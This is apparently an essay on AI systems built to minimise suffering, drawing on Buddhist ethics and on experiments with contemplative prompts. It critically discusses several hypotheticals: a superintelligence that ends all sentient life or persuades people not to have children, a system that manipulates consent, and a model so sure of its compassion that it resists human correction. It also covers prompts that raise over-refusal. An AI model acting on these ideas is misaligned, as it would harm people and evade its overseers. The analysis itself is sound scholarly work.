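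Metzinger turned this reasoning into a thought experiment in *Benevolent Artificial Anti-Natalism (BAAN)* (2017). Anti-natalism is the view that it is bad to come into existence. He imagines a superintelligence that is better than people at moral reasoning and fully respects the values they gave it. It discovers that conscious beings suffer far more often than they could ever discover themselves, because an "existence bias", an evolved drive to go on living at almost any cost, makes them overlook it. It also notices that people think helping someone who is suffering is more urgent than making a happy person happier, and infers that they value reducing suffering above increasing joy. Since nobody can suffer from their own non-existence, it concludes that it would be best for future beings never to exist.

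Metzinger presents this scenario as an aid to thinking, without assigning it any probability, and he accepts that the claim about how much people suffer might be false. The step from urgency to priority is also weak. An ambulance should have right of way over a wedding procession, but that doesn't make weddings worthless.

Gloor objects in *A reply to Thomas Metzinger's BAAN thought experiment* that the result depends on what the designers meant by ethics. A machine that inferred people's values from their choices would never conclude that their wish to live was a bias. A machine that worked out what people would want if they were better informed could reach many different answers, depending on how it resolved inconsistencies in their values.

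This is a good reply to a machine that arrives at its goal by reasoning, but it doesn't help designers who have already made minimising suffering the goal. Metzinger had earlier called that case the "problem of the anti-natalist robot". Such a robot might plan to kill every sentient being painlessly and without warning. A more moderate version would respect the right to life of those already born but prevent any further births.

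Philosophers use the same scenario against negative utilitarianism, the family of views that give reducing suffering priority over increasing happiness. Knutsson (2017) calls this "world destruction argument" the most common objection to such views, and notes that people who make it often hold another view that judges acts by their consequences. Those views have a similar problem, because a system that maximised happiness would replace humanity with happier beings if it could.

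### Strong and weak pessimism

Baker, discussing a Buddhist version of the argument, distinguishes strong pessimism, the view that life contains no goods, from weak pessimism, the view that it contains goods but more bad than good. For a strong pessimist, awakening takes a person from a negative state to a neutral one. If there is no rebirth, instant death would do the same. A strong pessimist who wanted the best for everyone would have to accept the "null-bomb" implication that the best possible act is to destroy all sentient life permanently. Baker considers this a decisive reason to reject strong pessimism.

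Contestabile, in *Negative Utilitarianism and Buddhist Intuition*, says that some forms of Buddhism treat non-existence as a perfect state. But Baker has good textual evidence for the weaker reading. The Buddha calls nirvana "the greatest bliss" and denies that awakened people simply cease to exist when they die. Śāntideva asks what the point of liberation without sweetness would be, and wishes all beings immeasurable life.

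Baker also argues that an experience can contain dukkha and still be good overall, as a great novel can contain a misprint. Someone who walks by a lake and feels glad to be alive may also faintly wish for brighter colours and can't make the view last, but it would be strange to conclude that the walk was bad.

Breyer (2015), in *The Cessation of Suffering and Buddhist Axiology*, argues that the cessation of suffering is the only thing valued for its own sake in the Pali tradition. A designer who accepted this would still need to know whether cessation counts when nobody is there to experience it. Breyer suggests that Buddhists value the conscious experience of freedom from dukkha, which would make an empty world neutral and a world of awakened beings good.

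Baker's suggestion works well as a reading of Buddhism but is harder to use as an objective. He is willing to grant, on the Buddhists' behalf, that humanity's total welfare has been negative so far and may be negative now. The table assigns the present world invented values of 40 units of good and 60 of dukkha.

| World | Good | Dukkha | Strong pessimist's score (−dukkha) | Weak pessimist's score (good − dukkha) |
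|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Present | 40 | 60 | −60 | −20 |
| Everyone awakened | 100 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Twice as many people, all awakened | 200 | 0 | 0 | 200 |

If we count goods, the empty world is no longer the best one, but it still scores higher than the present one. A system would keep people alive only if it estimated a high enough chance that they would awaken. If failure meant staying at −20, the expected score of trying would be 100p − 20(1 − p), where p is the chance of success. That is above the empty world's score of 0 only when p is above one in six. Very few people have awakened in 2,500 years, so a system might well estimate a lower chance and choose extinction.

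In the last row, the system would have a reason to create as many awakened beings as possible, and perhaps to replace people who were slow to learn. Baker doubts that Buddhists would want this. They try to free beings who already suffer, and he thinks they would find it alien to create new beings so that those beings could overcome suffering too.

### Whether rebirth would stop the system

Traditional Buddhists have a quick answer to the null-bomb. Death doesn't end dukkha, because beings who die without awakening are reborn.

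A designer could give the system this belief, but it wouldn't protect anyone unless the system was almost certain of it. If the system thought there was a 10% chance that everyone would be reborn to the same amount of suffering, destroying the present world would cut the expected dukkha from 60 to 6. A capable system would also revise its estimate in light of the evidence, and many modern Buddhists doubt rebirth.

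Complete certainty about rebirth would bring other dangers. The system might neglect hospitals, which cure people only until their next illness or next life. It might also kill people whose next life looked better than this one. The monastic code describes monks who desire a sick man's wife and persuade him that he would be better off dead, since he has lived well and will go to heaven. In another story, monks disgusted with their own bodies hire Migalaṇḍika to kill them. He feels remorse afterwards until a god congratulates him on "helping across those who hadn't yet crossed", and then he kills many more.

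Some traditional cosmologies contain infinitely many beings. If their suffering adds up to an infinite total, no finite act can change it, and a system that minimised the total would have no reason to prefer any act to another. Buddhists who vow to save "numberless" beings don't seem troubled by this. Baker takes their lack of concern as a sign, though not a decisive one, that they were never trying to improve a total.

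### The rule against killing

In the monastic code, the Buddha responds to these deaths by expelling any monk who intentionally kills a human being, and then any monk who encourages someone to die. He makes no exception for kindness. When some monks praise death to a sick companion out of compassion and he dies, they are guilty. Another monk asks an executioner to kill a prisoner with a single blow instead of torturing him, as a system that minimised suffering would have done. The executioner agrees, and the Buddha rules that this monk has also committed an offence that requires expulsion.

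Scholars disagree about why compassion does not excuse killing, and the disagreement matters for machines. Damien Keown argues that the monks had a good motive but a wrong intention, because they turned against life, which is a basic good. Gethin finds no concept of a basic good in the Pali texts. He says the commentaries judge an act by the state of mind behind it, and that the decision to kill always comes from aversion and delusion. Even a king who smiles as he orders an execution feels aversion at the decisive moment. On this account, the monks wanted their friend dead without realising it, because they could not face his suffering.

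Gethin bases his reading closely on the commentaries, but it is less useful to a designer. If killing is wrong because of the killer's aversion, that reason may not apply to a machine that feels none. Keown's reading would apply to machines, but it adds life as a second value alongside the end of suffering.

The rule against killing also has gaps. Śāntideva, writing for Mahāyāna Buddhists, says that even forbidden acts are permitted to a compassionate person who sees that they will do good, and Metzinger's superintelligence meets both conditions by its own assessment. The monastic rule also doesn't oblige anyone to have children. Abortion counts as killing under the rule, but in two cases where a woman dies after a monk gives her medicine, the ruling is the same whether she wanted to conceive or to avoid conceiving. A system that obeyed the rule could still bring about human extinction by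 persuading everyone not to have children.

### Equanimity and resignation

A system could also reduce suffering by helping people accept conditions that they have good reason to resent. Amartya Sen's best-known example is a health survey in Bengal in 1944, the year after a famine began. Nearly half of the widowers described their health as poor or indifferent, compared with about one in forty widows. Widows were a notably deprived group, and Sen thought they reported so little ill health because they had learned to expect little.

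Martha Nussbaum, following earlier writers, calls such attitudes adaptive preferences. She describes malnourished women in a dry region of southern India who had no reliable clean water and did not protest until they learned about their rights from a government programme. By the designers' definition, the programme may have made these women suffer more, because they began to want something to stop.

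Nussbaum accepts some adjustments. People who give up a childhood wish to fly like a bird, for example, are better off without it. To distinguish such cases from injustice, she asks whether people have adjusted to lacking something on a list of what everyone should be able to have or do, which includes good health and safety from violence.

In the *Path of Purification*, the Buddhist writer Buddhaghosa calls indifference based on ignorance the "near enemy" of equanimity, meaning a fault that people easily mistake for the virtue. By that standard, women who didn't know they could have clean water were not showing equanimity.

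But someone can know her rights and still be resigned. A woman may know that she is entitled to equal pay and stay calm because she would lose her job if she protested. It would help to ask whether she would act if she safely could. The adept with a kidney stone meets pain without aversion and also sees a doctor, while a resigned person would leave the stone untreated. A useful test would therefore cover what people know and what options they have, as well as how calm they are. It still wouldn't establish that low pay is unjust when nobody minds it. Nussbaum's list could establish that, but she did not derive it from an account of suffering.

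An equanimous person and a resigned one can have the same score, just as a pay rise and lower expectations can give the same result in Hyvärinen's equation. A system would therefore produce whichever state took fewer resources, and teaching the women not to mind would probably cost less than laying water pipes.

### Animals that feel pain without aversion

The designers' definition also affects which animals count, because it requires aversion as well as pain. Baker says aversion requires at least a minimal sense of being someone for whom things can go well or badly. He thinks cows, chickens, pigs and fish very probably have this sense. He says some species, perhaps a tiny minority, may lack it, and he asks whether worms and insects have it.

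If the definition of suffering excludes some animals, a system could lower its score by shifting harm onto them. It might replace chicken farms with insect farms, or breed chickens that feel pain without minding it. Either change would be an improvement if the definition was right and a disaster if it was wrong, and the animals couldn't tell us whether they were suffering.

Metzinger would err on the side of caution and protect any creature with even a rudimentary self-model. A designer could instead weight each creature by the probability that it can suffer. If that probability were 1% for insects, a billion of them would count as much as 10 million animals known to suffer.

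Counting the suffering of more animals protects them from neglect but also strengthens the case for an empty world. Metzinger believes that wild animals suffer far more in total than people do. In a happier scenario he considers, the superintelligence rebuilds human minds so that people's lives are worth living. Even if everyone became a vegan Buddha, he writes, wild animals would still suffer, and perhaps no superintelligence could free them from it. If a system counted their suffering fully, the only solution it found might be to prevent them from existing.

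Some Buddhist reasons for sparing animals don't depend on aversion. *Buddhism and Animal Ethics* (Finnigan, 2017) reconstructs five arguments for extending non-violence to animals. Some appeal to the animals' wish not to suffer, but others appeal to compassion as a virtue, or to karma and reincarnation. In the commentaries that Gethin translates, a monk who knowingly crushes a bedbug's egg while cleaning a mattress commits an offence, whether or not the egg is averse to being crushed.

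### Repairs

The simplest fix is to require consent, so that nobody would have to accept sedation, meditation or death. Most people would refuse death. But a system designed to minimise suffering would still have a reason to obtain consent by persuasion or by making the alternatives worse. Animals and future people can't consent. The Buddhist rule against killing isn't based on consent either, since many of the monks who died had asked to be killed. A consent requirement comes from respect for people's choices, which an account of suffering doesn't supply.

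A second repair is to restrict the methods the system may use. Socrethics, a website on suffering-focused ethics, says that philosophers who worry about the totalitarian potential of negative utilitarianism add human rights to it as a "side constraint". The system would then minimise suffering without violating anyone's rights.

The monastic code shows how much detail such a constraint requires. Besides direct killing, it covers ordering a death through a chain of messengers, digging a pit, leaving poison within reach and frightening someone to death with talk of hell. A monk who praises death in writing commits an offence for every character he writes. Restraining a few hundred monks took all these rules. The code also excuses deaths that nobody intended, and the same exception might allow a system to cause a death that it foresaw but did not aim at.

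Some suffering-focused writers think their view can oppose killing without appealing to other values. Work published by the Center for Reducing Suffering emphasises the gap between theory and practice, and explores reasons to oppose painless killing strongly even if only suffering matters. Such reasons are easy to find when the agent is human. A person's plan to destroy the world would probably fail, terrify the survivors and discredit anyone trying to reduce suffering. But these reasons depend on the attempt being likely to go wrong, so they weaken as a system becomes more capable.

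The other main repair is to value several things at once. Gloor thinks that looking only at how people feel leaves out their life goals and what gives their lives meaning. In *beyond the removal of suffering* (Love of All Wisdom, 2017), a Buddhist philosopher also questions whether ending suffering should be the only aim, and considers the joys of family life worthwhile. The conscious freedom that Baker proposes is the closest of these goods to the contemplative account of suffering, but a designer who adds it is no longer just minimising suffering. Family life and personal projects are further from that account, and someone must decide how much suffering each is worth.

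Gloor would settle such questions by compromise. He wants a future that has the widest possible support, contains comparatively little suffering and has safeguards against catastrophic mistakes. He thinks the requirement for wide support probably rules out universal anti-natalism. That requirement would also let rock climbers keep their sore muscles and occasional fear of falling, which a system that only minimised suffering would try to remove.

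## Contemplative principles as written guidance for AI models

A system that minimises suffering goes wrong because its goal is to lower the total amount of suffering. Contemplative teachers rarely give their students a goal of this kind. They train students to notice their own impulses and care about other people, and expect better actions to follow. A developer could take a similar approach with an AI model by including the teachings in the text that guides it. Whether this would be faithful to Buddhism depends on whether Buddhist ethics requires anyone to maximise an outcome.

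### Whether Buddhist ethics has an outcome to maximise

The early Buddhist discourses probably don't specify a value target for AI. Baker explains that the Buddha recommends compassion towards all beings mainly because cultivating it is part of a person's own path to liberation, rather than because it produces the best result for the world. The philosopher Jake Davis, whom Baker quotes, accepts that the path ends dukkha only "in one's own world of experience". An AI built on these texts alone would therefore not have the goal of reducing the world's total dukkha. It might not have a path to follow either, since it may have no dukkha of its own.

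Śāntideva seems more concerned with the total amount of suffering. He writes that he should dispel other people's suffering because it is suffering like his own, and that anyone with reason to prevent some suffering has reason to prevent all of it. Charles Goodman, in *Consequences of Compassion* (2009), reads such verses as consequentialism, the view that the right act is the one with the best results. Goodman counts both virtue and happiness as good results.

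Damien Keown, in *The Nature of Buddhist Ethics* (1992), compares Buddhism with Aristotle instead. On this reading, wisdom and compassion are part of awakening itself, so they matter for more than their results. Jay Garfield calls Buddhist ethics a "moral phenomenology" that trains people to experience the world without putting themselves at its centre. He expects friendliness and care to follow from this change in "how we see".

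Suppose a hospice volunteer can sit with a dying stranger this evening or raise money for painkillers. On Goodman's reading, she has to estimate which would do more good. On Keown's, she asks what a wise and compassionate person would do. On Garfield's, she first has to see the stranger's fear as mattering as much as her own. She might choose the bedside on all three readings, but a developer who followed Goodman might write an objective function, one who followed Keown might describe good character, and one who followed Garfield might train how a model represents the people it deals with.

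Baker doubts that the evidence can settle the matter, because Śāntideva wrote a religious poem to inspire people to become bodhisattvas. Garfield describes Buddhist moral teaching as many apparently disconnected observations that will not all fit together neatly. That is a point in favour of written guidance, because it doesn't have to turn them into one number.

### The four principles

Laukkonen and colleagues chose their four principles because they think the principles describe reality instead of prescribing behaviour, a view close to Garfield's. They imagine a climber so intent on reaching the summit of Everest that he steps over an injured climber. A rule against abandoning people might stop him, but they would prefer him to be present enough to notice the injured person.

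| Principle | Meaning | Instruction to a model | Danger it is meant to prevent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mindfulness | Continuous, non-judgmental awareness of one's own mental processes | Watch your reasoning for biases and harmful impulses, and correct them | Hidden goals that develop during training |
| Emptiness | Beliefs, goals and values are approximate and depend on context | Hold objectives lightly and revise them in the light of new evidence | Pursuing one goal at any cost |
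| Non-duality | The boundary between self and other is a mental construction | Remember that harming others harms the whole | Seeking power or exploiting people |
| Boundless care | Unconditional care for the flourishing of all beings | Treat every being's suffering as a sign of your own misalignment | Being harmless but indifferent |

Under non-duality, the model would still distinguish itself from the user because it needs that distinction to act, but it would treat the distinction as a practical convenience.

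Laukkonen and colleagues propose three ways to put these principles into a model. Engineers could build them into its architecture, using mathematics like the free-energy expression for care. They could write a "wisdom charter" as the list of principles in Constitutional AI. Or they could reward a reasoning model for contemplative steps in its written reasoning, such as pausing to question an assumption. For a first experiment, the team only added the principles to the prompt, which is much simpler.

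### The test on GPT-4o

The researchers took 100 requests from AILuminate, a benchmark of potentially harmful requests about subjects such as violent crime, self-harm and hate speech. They gave each request to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, under seven conditions. GPT-4o then graded the answers from 0 to 100.

| Added to the request | Average score | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 59.4 | |
| Emptiness | 64.7 | 5.2 |
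| Prior relaxation | 68.9 | 9.4 |
| Mindfulness | 69.4 | 10.0 |
| Non-duality | 71.3 | 11.8 |
| Boundless care | 71.6 | 12.2 |
| All four principles | 74.7 | 15.3 |

The gain from all four principles was 0.96 standard deviations, which is large. Every gain except the one from emptiness was statistically significant.

The grading favoured the contemplative prompts. Harmfulness, clear refusals, bias and admitting uncertainty made up 60% of the mark. The other 40% was for wisdom, empathy and constructive guidance, and the grader was instructed to look for "deep philosophical understanding". One user asked for help cheating in a test the next day. Without a contemplative prompt, GPT-4o replied that it couldn't assist. With the boundless-care prompt, it sympathised, declined to help with cheating and suggested talking to the teacher and studying the most important topics. The second answer is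 kinder and more useful, but no safer. If the contemplative answers scored 38 points higher on wisdom, empathy and guidance, and the same on everything else, the overall score would rise by 0.4 × 38 = 15.2 points, almost exactly the gain in the table.

The experiment also had no control prompt that asked for caution in ordinary words. The full contemplative prompt includes the question "What potential harm might arise from different responses?", which doesn't depend on the idea of emptiness. The closest thing to a control is the prior relaxation prompt, which had the model first answer five questions about its biases, the possible harms, the ethics of the request and the limits of its knowledge. The questions are mostly ordinary, though the prompt also includes a line about holding beliefs lightly. This prompt produced over 60% of the gain from all four principles.

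The experiment shows that a paragraph of instructions can make GPT-4o's answers more considerate, by GPT-4o's own standards. It did not measure anyone's suffering. In one example, a man asks for psychological tricks to stop his girlfriend from leaving him. Both the standard and the contemplative answers are refusals. The standard one includes suggestions to have an honest conversation, seek counselling and prepare for a break-up. The contemplative one includes a Buddhist diagnosis he did not ask for, that grasping "often increases suffering for everyone involved", and a request that he observe his fear. Laukkonen and colleagues prefer the contemplative answer and call the standard one somewhat clinical, but nobody asked a man in this situation which answer helped him.

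### Repeats with games and other models

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. Each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets nothing. Shimo, in *Prompt-Based Alignment Has a Ceiling*, reports that Laukkonen's team found the contemplative principles increased models' cooperation in this game by more than 7 standard deviations. An effect that large usually means that repeated runs barely differed from one another, so the figure reflects the models' consistency as well as the size of the change.

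Shimo, who builds AI agents, repeated the test with three small models. Each played 20 rounds against each of six fixed strategies, with and without the principles.

| Model | Cooperation, all opponents | Cooperation with an opponent that always defects |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 (7B) | 52.5% → 99.2% | 5% → 95% |
| Qwen 3.5 (9B) | 61.7% → 70.0% | 10% → 20% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 75.0% → 87.5% | 10% → 25% |

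With the principles in its prompt, Qwen 2.5 cooperated in 19 of 20 rounds with an opponent that never did, and scored 1 point to the opponent's 96. Its total score across all six opponents fell from 285 to 271. Shimo calls this "blind compassion" and concludes that smarter models are harder to influence with such prompts. One trial on each of three models is too little evidence for that. But the result does show that more cooperation isn't always better, since this model rewarded an opponent for exploiting it.

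The contemplative content may also be unnecessary. Phelps (2025) gave GPT-3.5 simple roles and found that it cooperated more in the altruistic and cooperative roles than in the control condition, and less in the selfish and competitive ones.

In *Worldviews in Large Language Models*, Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen (2026) ran a better test on eight newer models from six companies, comparing a 171-word version of the four principles with one-sentence identities such as "You are a philosopher." The models responded to 300 harmful requests involving hazardous science. All but one also responded to 250 harmless requests that only sound dangerous, such as how to kill a Python process (stop a computer program).

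The contemplative prompt sharply increased the share of safe answers and made the models refuse only slightly more of the harmless requests. Telling a model that it was a philosopher made little difference. Telling it that it was an accountant who helps clients evade taxes also made it much safer, but mostly by making it refuse more requests of every kind.

This is better evidence than the GPT-4o experiment because it shows that the contemplative prompt did more than make models cautious. It still lacks a comparison with an equally long prompt that asks for care in ordinary words. The gains came from the weaker models. Claude Opus 5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol already gave safe answers more than 90% of the time, so the test could hardly show an improvement in them. The other five started between 36% and 72%.

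Lopez-Sola and colleagues also gave the models questionnaires about the world. After the contemplative prompt, models described the world as safer and more alive, and agreed more often that truth is relative and that nature is conscious. The researchers suggest that a model's worldview is more basic than the character it plays and influences what it does, much as Garfield puts seeing before acting. But the prompt included the claim that all beliefs are provisional, which is an obvious possible explanation for the answers about truth. The researchers acknowledge that they would need to examine the models' internals to find out whether these answers reflect anything that guides behaviour elsewhere.

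In another experiment, they let two copies of a model talk freely for 60 messages. Four of the seven models drifted into meditative and spiritual language, a pattern Anthropic had earlier called a "spiritual bliss" attractor in Claude. Models generally handled harmful requests more safely after these conversations, especially when the conversation had turned spiritual. But on one model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, a dialogue about arithmetic also made harmful requests less likely to succeed. Much of the improvement may therefore come from having a long, calm conversation, whatever its topic.

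Later tests may relate more closely to suffering. Sprigler, Bogard and colleagues (2026) describe software for comparing models on mental-health tasks in *Toward Contemplative LLM*. They plan to use it to test contemplative prompts but have not finished that part.

### How emptiness fits with care

Two of the four principles, emptiness and boundless care, seem to conflict. Laukkonen and colleagues infer from emptiness that there are no universal, always-true values that designers could or should put into a machine, but boundless care looks like such a value. The emptiness prompt instructs the model to treat all directives as guidelines "rather than fixed imperatives", while the care prompt makes alleviating suffering the "foundational criterion" for interpreting rules. If that criterion is also just a guideline, a persuasive user might talk the model out of it, and if it is fixed, the designers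 have exempted one value from emptiness.

Laukkonen and colleagues answer that wisdom and compassion, like the two wings of a bird, only work together. For a written charter, they suggest learning how much confidence to place in each clause in each context, and questioning even the clauses about emptiness. But neither this proposal nor their formulas prevent confidence in care from falling.

Śāntideva argues that if there is no lasting self, I have no special reason to prevent my own suffering before anyone else's. Emptiness therefore supports care by removing a bias against other people. The scholar Paul Williams objected in *Altruism and Reality* (1998) that pain makes no sense without someone who is in pain, so denying the person undermines the reason to help. Even if Śāntideva can answer Williams, his argument shows only that everyone's suffering matters equally. Caring about nobody's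 suffering, including one's own, would be just as consistent, so the concern itself has to come from somewhere else.

A doctor can change her mind about a treatment without reconsidering whether the patient matters. A model could likewise be ready to revise its beliefs about how to help people while remaining firmly concerned for them. This seems the most sensible way to combine the principles, and it fits the GPT-4o results, in which emptiness alone had the weakest effect. However, it gives up the claim that all goals are provisional.

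Models may not need protection from relativism itself. When Lopez-Sola and colleagues compared prompts, the models that shifted most towards a relative moral standard also tended to show the largest increases in safe answers (correlation 0.66). But they also tended to refuse harmless requests more often (0.53), so the relativism may have been part of a general caution.

### Objections from Buddhist scholarship

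Laukkonen and colleagues expect a non-dual system to resist becoming a tool of war, because it would be at war with itself. But someone who believes there is ultimately no self can also conclude that there is nobody to kill. Brian Victoria's *Zen at War* (1997) documents Japanese Zen teachers who supported their country's wars in the twentieth century and used teachings about selflessness to justify obedience and killing.

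Laukkonen and colleagues accept that people can misuse contemplative insights, but argue that designers could make the insights intrinsic to a machine's picture of the world. Some of the Zen teachers had practised for decades, which should have made the insights as intrinsic as they can be in a person. Either these teachers lacked genuine insight, or genuine insight doesn't prevent such conclusions. A designer who chose the first explanation would need a way to recognise genuine insight, and teachers disagree about who has it.

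Laukkonen and colleagues define mindfulness as non-judgmental, yet they prompt the model to spot harmful impulses, which requires judgment. Georges Dreyfus, a scholar of Buddhism, argued in 2011 that the non-judgmental definition is modern, and that Buddhists traditionally took mindfulness to involve memory and evaluation. The prompt is therefore closer to the traditional view than their definition is. But a model that evaluates its impulses needs a standard for what counts as harmful, which must come from the other principles or from its earlier training.

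Laukkonen and colleagues reply to critics who fear that the principles bring religion into AI that therapists have already made mindfulness secular, and that designers can remove the harmful parts of a tradition. But designers may also remove useful parts. The four principles don't include the Buddhist precepts, such as the one against killing. The monastic code did not excuse the monks who, out of compassion, encouraged a sick companion to die. But the boundless-care prompt tells a model to "remain flexible in applying rules" so that its actions reflect compassion, and a model that took this literally could reason as those monks did.

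### Flourishing that people define for themselves

By May 2026, Laukkonen was advocating a broader approach. In *Positive Alignment*, he and a larger group, including researchers at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, argue that current training steers models away from harm without giving them anything good to aim for. A model can satisfy a long list of safety rules and still flatter its users or waste their time. The group compares this focus on avoiding harm to negative utilitarianism. Both focus on the bad, which is easier to agree on and measure than the good.

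Much of the case for choosing suffering as a target rested on that ease, which the group is willing to give up. They want AI systems to support flourishing, which covers health, meaning, character, close relationships and satisfaction with life. They cite neuroscientists who define flourishing as more than an absence of distress, so on their account a flourishing life can include suffering. They warn against systems that treat well-being "as a single objective to maximize".

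Under this approach, people and communities would decide what flourishing means for them, and a user could also choose a model that simply follows instructions. The group distinguishes guidance a person has agreed to from goals someone else imposes. An assistant could help the grieving widow keep her husband's memory alive if that is what she wants, without first deciding whether grief is a kind of clinging.

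This handles disagreements between traditions better than any formula, but it has trouble with adaptive preferences. If Nussbaum's women in India had defined flourishing for themselves before they learned about their rights, they might not have mentioned clean water. The group rejects the view that all preferences are equally good, but it wants users and communities to keep the final say. A system would still have to decide when to question someone's stated goals, and who speaks for a community whose members disagree.

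### What a constitution can carry

Anthropic's January 2026 constitution is a working example of guidance that calls for care without specifying a quantity to minimise. Claude should consider users' well-being, including their long-term flourishing, without being paternalistic. It must weigh well-being alongside many other things, including autonomy, privacy and access to information. If someone wants to do something legal that endangers only themselves, Claude may express concern but should generally respect the decision. For example, Claude would give a rock climber advice about ropes rather than try to talk them out of climbing.

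Anthropic generally prefers to cultivate judgment, because rules can't anticipate every situation. In this respect the constitution resembles Keown's reading of Buddhism more than Goodman's. It also notes that many human traditions encourage people to hold their ideas of selfhood lightly, and suggests that this might help Claude too. But it keeps a few absolute prohibitions for the most dangerous cases, such as helping to make weapons capable of mass casualties. A charter that told a model to treat *every* directive as flexible would weaken those prohibitions when someone was arguing hardest against them.

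When written guidance calls for judgment, readers of the same text can reach different verdicts. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) compares this problem to interpreting laws. The people who label training examples may use their discretion arbitrarily, and a model may fail to imitate how they use it. An instruction to relieve suffering would leave both the labelers and the model a lot of discretion.

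Ideas can also change when they are condensed into a clause. One of the sets of principles in *Reflect* (2026) includes a clause telling a model to follow the "Buddhist middle path" by avoiding "extreme refusals or endorsements". In the Buddha's first discourse, the middle way runs between indulging in sense pleasures and tormenting oneself. The clause may be good advice for a chatbot, but it resembles the Buddhist teaching mainly in wording. Survey participants rated from 1 to 5 how well answers followed it, which they could do without knowing anything about dukkha.

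Many alignment researchers would worry most about control. Laukkonen and colleagues argue that people won't be able to enforce rules on an AI more intelligent than they are, so its morality must be its own. They imagine an AI that does not see itself as the property of any company or country. In its constitution, Anthropic instead asks Claude to put not undermining human oversight above its broader ethical aims for now, because training may have left Claude with mistaken values that it can't detect. These positions are compatible if developers try both to instil good values and to keep the ability to correct them. But a model sure of its own compassion might see correction as an obstacle to helping people.

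Laukkonen and colleagues recognise that a model could learn to sound wise without serving the charter's purpose, and that companies could advertise such a model as compassionate. They propose independent inspection, like the certification of organic food. But there is no test for wisdom comparable to the pesticide tests available to food inspectors. In the researchers' own experiment, GPT-4o both wrote the answers and graded them for wisdom.
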